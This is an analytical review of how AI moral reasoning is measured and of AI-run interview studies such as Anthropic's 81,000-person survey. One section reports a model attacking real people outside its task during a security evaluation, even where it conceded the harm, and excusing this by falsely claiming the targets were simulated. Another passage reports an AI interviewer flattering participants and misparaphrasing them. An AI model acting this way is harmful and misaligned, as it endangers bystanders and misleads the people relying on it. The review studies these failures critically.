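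In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected open-ended answers to six dilemmas from 13 newer models and had another model assign each answer to one of Kohlberg's six stages. It placed 86% of the answers in the two highest stages, compared with roughly 20% for human adults. The average stage ranged only from 5.28 for the stolen food dilemma to 5.61 for the trolley dilemma, and asking the models to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that the models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning without the development behind it.

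The uniformity is suspicious, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest. Only the stage label stayed the same across problems, which does not make the models' responses indistinguishable, as they claim. Two answers can both appeal to principle and have little else in common. They also report that some models gave high-stage reasons for choices more typical of a lower stage. But Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices, so calling a choice "low-stage" requires an assumption that his theory does not supply.

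### Grading reasons against written criteria

*MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, sets out what good reasoning should contain for each of 1,000 scenarios. In some, a person wants advice, for example about whether to eat a friend's unappealing meal. In others, the AI itself must act, for example as a research assistant that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each scenario, 23,018 in all, and a second expert reviewed every list.

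Each criterion carries a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). An answer should score 100% if it meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones, and 0% if it does the reverse. The simplest such rule adds up the weights of the positive criteria an answer meets and the negative ones it avoids, ignoring minus signs, and divides by the total weight. Suppose a list has positive criteria worth 3, 3, 2 and 1, and a negative one worth −3 for recommending something illegal. An answer that misses one criterion worth 3 but recommends nothing illegal scores (3 + 2 + 1 + 3)/12, or 75%. If it also recommended something illegal, it would score 50%.

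Another language model checks whether an answer meets each criterion. The team first graded the private reasoning that models write before answering, or a summary of it where the company does not release the full text. On average, the 14 models met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about logically weighing considerations against each other.

Longer reasoning has more chances to meet a criterion, so the team also published scores corrected for length. For example, a score of 60 for 3,000 characters of reasoning falls to 20, while a score of 40 for 1,000 characters stays at 40. The smallest model scored highest in three of the five model families before the correction, and the largest scored highest in four of the five after it. Whether larger models score higher on moral reasoning therefore depends on how much the scoring penalizes length.

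Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the criteria make models look worse than they are. The instructions to the experts had asked for criteria that most good answers would meet. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public scenarios and rewrite those that were too specific, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed the changes. Together they changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Here are some of the results:

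| Model | Original criteria | Rewritten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.6 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B (small) | 72.4 | 89.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B (small) | 69.7 | 89.0 |

Newer models have since replaced the large ones in the table, but the study's main finding is about the test. Changing the wording moved every score by 17 to 21 points, far more than the gap between most of the models. Many of the original criteria did have the fault that Zhu and Lazar describe. Some combined two demands, and others included a word such as "honestly" that made them harder to meet.

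It is less clear that the higher scores are the accurate ones. A model small enough to run on a laptop now scores within a point of GPT-5.4. Either small models reason about morality almost as well as large ones, or the rewritten criteria are so easy to meet that they don't separate good reasoning from mediocre reasoning. Experts wrote deliberately weak, middling and strong answers for the benchmark, and the original criteria separated them. Grading those answers with the rewritten criteria would help show which explanation is right.

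Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write the criteria, as the experts had done. The lists by three leading models covered 84 to 89% of what the experts had included. They also contained many points the experts had left out, but the largest group of these concerned good form, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The experts and the models each had about 900 points about consequences that the other had missed.

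They say that without a human comparison nobody can tell whether a score of 60 is good or bad, but a small comparison does exist. Experts wrote strong answers of about 500 words each to 30 of the scenarios, and these averaged only 53 to 55 under the original criteria. Models usually write longer answers, so this does not prove that they reason better than philosophers, but it does suggest that 70 is not a poor score.

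### Linking a score to a harm

None of these scores shows what would go wrong if it were lower. *Measuring What Matters*, the review of nearly 800 ethics measures, offers a framework for connecting a measure to possible harm. The measure quantifies an attribute of one component of the system, and a criterion sets the acceptable limit. Crossing that limit creates a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm. In lending, for instance, the attribute might be how loan approvals are distributed, the criterion equal approval rates across groups, the hazard an unequal distribution, and the harm a family being denied a loan.

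For a chatbot that gives moral advice, the attribute might be whether it notices that a third person is in danger. The criterion could be that it does so in 99 of 100 test conversations. If it falls short, users may act on advice that ignores the danger, and someone may get hurt. A developer who reasons this way has to justify setting the limit at 99 rather than 90, which reporting an average of 89.3 does not require. The framework's users must set the limit themselves and decide which harms count.

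In the review, all the measures of dignity, solidarity, and freedom and autonomy concerned how users interact with the system's output. Most moral benchmarks cover only the output, so they can miss cases where users stop thinking for themselves because the answers sound wise.

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and others, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The distinction matters most in situations that nobody has tested. UAB, the university of one of the researchers, gives the example of an AI model that decides how to allocate organ transplants. If the model gets the test cases right only because they resemble its training text, its success is little evidence of how it would handle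 an unusual patient.

The researchers recommend combining adversarial tests, which try to make an apparent ability fail, with confirmatory tests, which look for positive evidence of it. They acknowledge that systems used around the world need a new standard because of moral pluralism, the existence of several reasonable moral outlooks.

### Knowing that an act is harmful and doing it anyway

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was evaluating the computer-security skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the situation in simulations. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found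 similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 showed the problem most clearly.

If a benchmark had included a question about whether such an attack was acceptable, the model would have answered correctly. The question points to the moral problem, but during the task the model has to notice the problem itself and let it override the goal. The software developers who read vignettes about a code of ethics were also only answering questions. With a model, though, researchers can ask the question, then observe its behavior, and repeat both many times.

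The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. A model that uses a bad argument whenever it permits the attack is unreliable, even if the model believes the argument and does not knowingly accept the harm. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning shows that it suspects a simulation.

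### Transcripts, panels and users

Researchers found the invalid justifications because they analysed the model's reasoning as well as its actions. Reading transcripts closely can reveal a pattern nobody had thought to test for, but it is slow. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts for cases in which models had reached real systems during tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and the company's own model, Claude, then reviewed them. At five minutes each, people would have needed about 770,000 hours, or more than 400 working years.

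The search found four incidents, all of which the company already knew about. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one because it left out a set of transcripts it should have included. Reading on this scale depends on what the first scan selects. A scan for web addresses would miss a conversation in which a model talked a lonely user out of seeing a friend. A person who read 200 conversations from start to finish might notice that, but could not say how often it happens across millions. A second reader might see only sensible advice in the same conversation.

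Expert panels can compare reasons that nobody listed in advance, and their members can explain why they disagree, but panels are expensive. To check the automatic grader for MoReBench, two experts each made 7,176 yes-or-no judgments, covering three models' answers to 100 scenarios. If each judgment took a minute, the two experts together spent nearly 240 hours, whereas the model that the team chose as grader did the work for $1.91. A different panel might also apply different standards. Of the 53 experts who wrote MoReBench's criteria, 83% came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and nearly three-quarters were men.

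Interviews with users could show what happens after the conversation ends. Someone who asked a chatbot whether to tell a dying parent about a family quarrel could say what they had left out of the question, whether they followed the advice and how they feel about it now. A transcript would not include this information. But an hour-long interview covers one person, people may not remember what they thought before they asked, and those with the most painful stories may refuse. Researchers may also be unable to repeat the study exactly, because the company may have replaced the model. User satisfaction is weak evidence of good advice, because people can mistake fluent writing for wisdom. In a study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, an AI model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise.

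### Whether a model with a checklist is using judgment

One apparent compromise is for philosophers to write criteria that a model applies thousands of times. Writing the criteria is qualitative work, much like drawing up codes for interview transcripts, and applying them also takes interpretation. To decide whether an answer considers a "suitable and humane" solution, a grader needs some grasp of what counts as humane.

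The grading model's labels do not always match the experts'. In its worst category, it scored about 76 on the F1 measure, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives and gives 100 for a perfect match. The experts did not always agree with each other either. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Grading against a list of criteria differs from qualitative research mainly in how it handles answers that do not fit. A researcher who finds a puzzling passage while coding interviews can change the codes and go back through the earlier transcripts. The grading model can only mark each of the experts' criteria yes or no. If an answer raises a consideration that all the experts missed, that point earns no credit unless a person reads the answer and adds a criterion. The same grader should give the same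 answers nearly the same scores each time, but only because interpretation stopped when the list was finished.

A team could periodically review its list of criteria by having people read a sample of the failed items and decide whether the answer or the criterion was at fault. Zhu and Lazar's revision did something similar on a large scale, but one model proposed the new wording and another approved it. Models therefore largely determined what counts as good moral reasoning by models, and the experts who wrote the original criteria did not review the changes.

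## Interviews conducted and analysed by AI

Language models can now interview people and code what they say. Researchers have usually had to choose between interviewing a few dozen people, which cannot show how common a view is, and surveying thousands using ready-made answers. Anthropic has used its model Claude to interview more than 80,000 people about AI, and says this approach "bridges the typical tradeoff" between depth and volume.

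### How Claude ran the interviews

Anthropic (2025) first tried the method on 1,250 professionals recruited through websites that pay people for small tasks. They included 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work. Researchers gave Claude their research goals, their hypotheses about each group and advice on good interviewing. Claude drafted the questions and the order of the conversation, and the researchers edited the plan. Claude then interviewed each participant by text for 10 to 15 minutes, adapting its questions to the answers. Afterwards, a researcher worked with Claude to answer the research questions from the transcripts. A separate AI tool grouped the transcripts into themes and counted how many participants raised each one.

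For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude.ai users to take part in the larger study, *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026). The 80,508 participants lived in 159 countries and used 70 languages. Their interviews took 10 to 15 minutes each, which adds up to between 13,000 and 20,000 hours of conversation, or about ten years' work for one full-time interviewer.

One participant saved the conversation and published it as *anthropic research subject #80,508*. Claude asked what the participant had last used a chatbot for, and what AI should do for them if they "could wave a magic wand". The participant wanted help with research and planning so they could work like an orchestra conductor. Claude asked why that role mattered, when AI had come close to providing it, and how AI might develop in ways contrary to what the participant valued. The participant replied that some tools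 produce good work from almost no input, which makes careful thought seem pointless. A questionnaire would probably not have produced this answer.

The transcript also shows some poor interviewing. Claude praised answer after answer ("a powerful image", "beautifully articulated"), which can teach a participant what kind of answer to give. When it finally asked whether there was anything else, the participant described a time of illness and stress when a chatbot had encouraged them to "keep spiraling". No planned question had brought this up, and Claude had asked at the start that health details be left out, so other people with similar stories may not have told them. Claude then referred to "losing your sense of self", which the participant had not said, and asked how AI systems should be designed. A human interviewer might have asked what the chatbot said or how the episode ended.

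Human interviewers also flatter participants and paraphrase them badly, but twenty interviewers have different habits, which partly cancel out. A habit of Claude's could affect all 80,508 conversations in the same direction.

### What people worried about

Anthropic used Claude to sort the transcripts. Claude put each person's hopes into one main category but could put their concerns into several. The most common concern was unreliability (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%) and human autonomy (21.9%), which included AI making decisions without oversight. The loss of people's own ability to think (16.3%) and weak governance (14.7%), such as having nobody liable when AI causes harm, were next. Only 5% raised bias and discrimination, though much research on fairness metrics addresses them. About 11% had no concerns.

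People often valued and feared the same thing. Those who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. One person in South Korea had confided in Claude while a friendship was strained, and said, "That's how I lost that friend". In the first study, a creative director who no longer hired a product photographer said, "my gain is another creative's loss". A survey that sorted people into optimists and pessimists would miss this overlap.

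However, the interview may have strengthened the link between hopes and fears. Claude asked for a hope and then for developments "contrary to your vision", which invites people to think of how that hope could go wrong. Anthropic replies that the interview's structure would affect every hope about equally, while the link ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times the expected rate. That rules out only a uniform effect. The effect could differ between hopes because it may be easier to imagine comfort turning into dependence than new economic opportunities turning into unemployment.

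The percentages also depend on which part of the interview the classifier is applied to. In answers to the question about concerns, 26.7% of people mentioned unreliability, but 37% discussed it substantially somewhere in the interview.

### A company interviewing its own customers

Anthropic (2026) also surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, through the polling company YouGov. The survey showed people a list of 20 possible harms, and its results were weighted to match the population. Many more people expressed each worry than in the interviews:

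| Concern | Raised in interviews with Claude users | Worried when shown a list, US public |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 22.3% | 64% |
| Losing the ability to think for oneself | 16.3% | 56% |
| Misinformation | 13.6% | 52% |

The survey reached a broader public than the interviews, but that probably explains only part of the gap. Among Americans who use AI at work every day, 54% were worried about job loss, while 24.6% of the North American interviewees raised jobs and the economy. The rest of the gap is probably due largely to how the questions were asked. The survey named each harm and counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried" about it, whereas interviewees had to bring up concerns themselves. The interview figures are therefore shares of people who mentioned a concern, and are a poor guide to how many would agree with it if asked.

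Anthropic acknowledges that its interviewees were active users who had already found the product worthwhile. Anthropic wrote the questions, built the interviewer and the classifiers, published the results and uses them to improve Claude. In its survey, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, the lowest share for any institution it asked about. People who distrust AI companies may decline an invitation from Anthropic, or may hold back in the interview.

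Anthropic has made some of its work easier to check. It released all the transcripts from the first study, so outsiders can code them again. It also compared what professionals said with records of how people use Claude. In the interviews, 65% said AI mainly worked with them on tasks and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them, but in the records the figures were 47% and 49%. The records covered different people, so this does not show that anyone misdescribed their own work. For sessions after 23 March 2026, Anthropic says it may combine a person's answers with summaries of that person's Claude use, which would allow a better check but reduce privacy. In a newer study about work, Anthropic invites a small random sample of users each month, but people can still ignore the invitation, and non-users are not included.

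Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) bases some of its conclusions on information that the interviews did not ask for directly. Claude inferred people's occupations and career stages from passing remarks, and rated how much more productive AI had made them on a scale from 1 to 7. A rating of 1 meant less productive, 2 meant no change, and 3 to 7 meant gains, so the average of 5.1 comes from a scale weighted towards gains. Another 42% gave no clear indication either way. flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says Claude Scores Itself Best Claude* objects that the company's model conducted the interviews, inferred the occupations and graded the benefits. This is a good reason to want an independent coder, but it does not show that the ratings are wrong. Anthropic says the inferences could be wrong and recommends checking the findings with surveys that ask directly.

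### How far to trust the labels

Anthropic's article on the 80,508 interviews gives no error rates for its classifiers and puts further detail on its methods in an appendix. In an earlier Anthropic study of people's chats with Claude, Claude's labels matched those of human raters in 84.3% of cases for the type of emotional conversation and in 93.9% for whether a chat was for creating content. *Clio Privacy Preserving Insights into Real World AI Use* reports that another Anthropic tool recovered the mix of topics in an artificial dataset with 94% accuracy.

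Agreement at that level can still give badly wrong figures for rare concerns. If 5% of interviewees mention discrimination, and a classifier finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will label about 95% of the interviews correctly. Yet it will report a share of 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.25%, nearly twice the true share. For a concern that 25% mention, the same classifier would report 26.25%. Interviewing more people does not reduce this error.

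An average also doesn't show whose interviews contain the errors. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao used language models to code interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bengali hosts in Bangladesh, and found that the errors varied with the speaker's characteristics. They recommend training a separate model on transcripts coded by trained researchers. The same problem could affect Anthropic's comparisons between regions, in which 18% of interviewees in Sub-Saharan Africa had no concerns, compared with 8% in North America. Anthropic suggests several explanations, including that AI has not yet entered many people's daily work in Sub-Saharan Africa. But if Claude misses more concerns in some of the 70 languages than in others, part of the regional difference comes from the classifier.

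A much harsher test, in September 2024, used Microsoft's Copilot on five datasets. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (De Paoli, 2025) re-examines one of them, which came from a study of 12 parents and 21 practitioners. The original researchers had found ten themes covering both groups, while Copilot produced eight, all about the parents. The original publication had 60 quotations, 57 of them word for word and three modified. Copilot gave eight quotations, seven of them invented and one altered.

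De Paoli objects that the experimenters gave Copilot the whole dataset at once, asked for every phase of the analysis in a single prompt and hardly tried to improve the result. The objection is fair, and much stronger models have appeared since. But busy researchers may use a chatbot this way. They could catch an invented quotation by searching the transcripts, but would find it harder to notice that the practitioners were missing unless they had read the interviews.

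### A suggested question in the middle of an interview

AI can also help a human interviewer decide what to ask next. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing*, had 17 people each lead an interview on a topic of their choice. One researcher played the interviewee. Another sat in as a second interviewer, typed the answers into OpenAI's GPT-4o and read out some of the follow-up questions it suggested. The 17 participants commented on these questions twice, first without knowing where they came from and then after the researchers told them.

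They worried about how the interviewee would feel. One said that an interviewer who keeps checking a screen seems not to be listening, and called a machine questioning a person "very impolite and disrespectful". Another imagined an AI telling an immigrant that their accent was unpleasant, and did not know how an interviewer could recover from that. Two others thought AI might make fewer mistakes than people if it followed guidelines and someone could step in.

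Some feared that people who are used to AI would find it easier to take part. One compared this to automated customer service, where callers who don't know the right keywords get no help. Privacy was another worry, because people with very private experiences might trust an interviewer less if an AI was listening, and uploading interviews to an outside company could break an institution's rules.

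They also discussed who is to blame when an AI interviewer asks an offensive question. One participant would accept the blame if they had built the model specially for interviews, but thought mistakes were normal for a general-purpose one. This seems backwards from the interviewee's point of view, since the insult is the same either way and the interviewee did not choose the tool. A researcher who uses a general-purpose chatbot is still responsible for choosing it.

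Most of the 17 were novices, and because a researcher played the interviewee, the study could not show whether real interviewees feel disrespected. Anthropic asked the 1,250 professionals in its study to rate their satisfaction with the conversation, and 97.6% gave it 5 or more out of 7. That is good evidence that paid volunteers do not mind a short typed interview about their work. But none of them spoke to a human interviewer, and the result is weak evidence of how a trafficking survivor or a parent under investigation would feel, since trust matters far more to them.

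### The open letter and the replies

Tanisha Jowsey, who led the Copilot test, also led an open letter that 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries signed. In the letter, *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025) argue that reflexive thematic analysis, in which themes are the researcher's own interpretations, needs a "subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher". Glessmer (2026) summarises the letter's three grounds for rejecting AI: it cannot make meaning, qualitative research should be done by humans, and the technology harms the environment and the workers who filter toxic content.

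Several replies object to a total ban. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, fear that a ban would isolate qualitative research from wider developments. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the signatories' main concerns but thinks they do not justify rejecting every use of generative AI. Greenhalgh also distinguishes analysis led by AI from analysis led by a person, a distinction that helps to show which tasks each objection covers.

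The argument about meaning is weak for transcription, because a researcher can still listen to the recording while correcting a machine's transcript. Researchers learn from listening, and a hesitation can matter, as when a participant in the anti-trafficking interviews had nothing more to say about profiling. Privacy is a more serious objection, because the recording may go to an outside company. Researchers can avoid this by running a model on their own computers, as some cited by De Paoli have done with sensitive data.

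Whether the signatories' objection applies to first coding depends on the kind of analysis. If the coder only applies a fixed list of codes, the work is close to content analysis, which they accept software can automate. In reflexive analysis, the codes change as the researcher's understanding does, so the objection applies to coding too. A model's suggested codes may also settle the researcher's view of an interview before they have read it.

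The objection is strongest for interpretation, and some advocates of AI tools share part of it. Beltoft and Galke (2025), in *Not Everything That Counts Can Be Counted*, say that a chatbot has no single point of view to describe, so it cannot offer the accountability that qualitative research requires. When Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that a participant had no way to talk about a harm because of their profession, a critic can ask the two researchers why, and they can defend the claim or withdraw it. A model can also produce a defence, but it faces no consequences if the claim is wrong.

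A researcher who gets an interpretation from a model, checks it against the transcripts and publishes it is as answerable for it as for one suggested by a colleague. Such checking is practical with fourteen interviews, but reading 80,508 transcripts at five minutes each would take about 6,700 hours. At that scale, a small team can answer for how it defined the categories and tested the classifier, but not for each label.

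De Paoli wants to replace the question of whether machines can interpret with a practical test, modelled on Alan Turing's, of whether a person working with a model can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's. This answers critics who say the results must be poor, but not the signatories, who would object even to identical results because they see analysis as something a person does. The test also needs a standard for "close enough", but two good reflexive analysts may interpret the same interviews differently. Glessmer reports a similar argument by Nguyen-Trung and Friese, who hold that agreement scores cannot validate AI for this kind of analysis because agreement was never its goal.

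Beltoft and Galke propose building tools specially for interpretive work, since general chatbots are opaque, change without notice and may expose private data. The prototype Cody suggests codes and records where each suggestion came from, so a researcher can check it before accepting it. Such tools would help with first coding and privacy. Their demand for reproducible results fits reflexive research less well, because reflexive researchers do not expect two people, or one person a year later, to produce the same codes. Beltoft and Galke also oppose using models in place of participants. A model trained on text up to 2020 might produce a confident claim that Danes view the United States favourably, even if Danish opinion has since changed.

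The signatories' objection about harm to workers and the environment applies to all of these tasks, and to specialised tools, however good the results are. The objection's strength depends on which model a researcher uses. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer point out in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?* that generative AI includes many models, many of them open and configurable. A small model uses less electricity, but people may still have done distressing work to filter its training data.

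### What disappears when themes are counted

Many of Anthropic's interviewees began by saying that they wanted to be more productive. When Claude asked what that would make possible, some said they wanted more time with their families. Someone who wanted to automate their emails could be classified under "professional excellence" after one question and under "time freedom" after two. The published shares (18.8% and 11.1%) partly depend on how far Claude pressed each person, which readers cannot tell from the percentages.

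A count also gives a passing remark the same weight as a fear that keeps someone awake. The person who lost a friend and someone who briefly mentions that teenagers spend too long talking to chatbots each add one to the count for dependency. Unreliability was the most common concern in the interviews, but many people raised it alongside other worries, and concern about jobs best predicted how someone felt about AI overall.

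The best reason to conduct 80,000 interviews may be to find rare views. If one person in 10,000 has a certain moral worry, fourteen random interviews have about a 0.14% chance of including it, and 80,508 have a 99.97% chance. But the worry could still go unnoticed, because a classifier with a fixed list will put an unfamiliar worry under the nearest heading or leave it out. Anthropic asked Claude to select representative quotations, which favours typical answers, whereas Do-Ngoc and Carmel learned much from K, the academic who did not fit the pattern. Researchers could ask the model for the interviews that fit its categories worst, and read those themselves.
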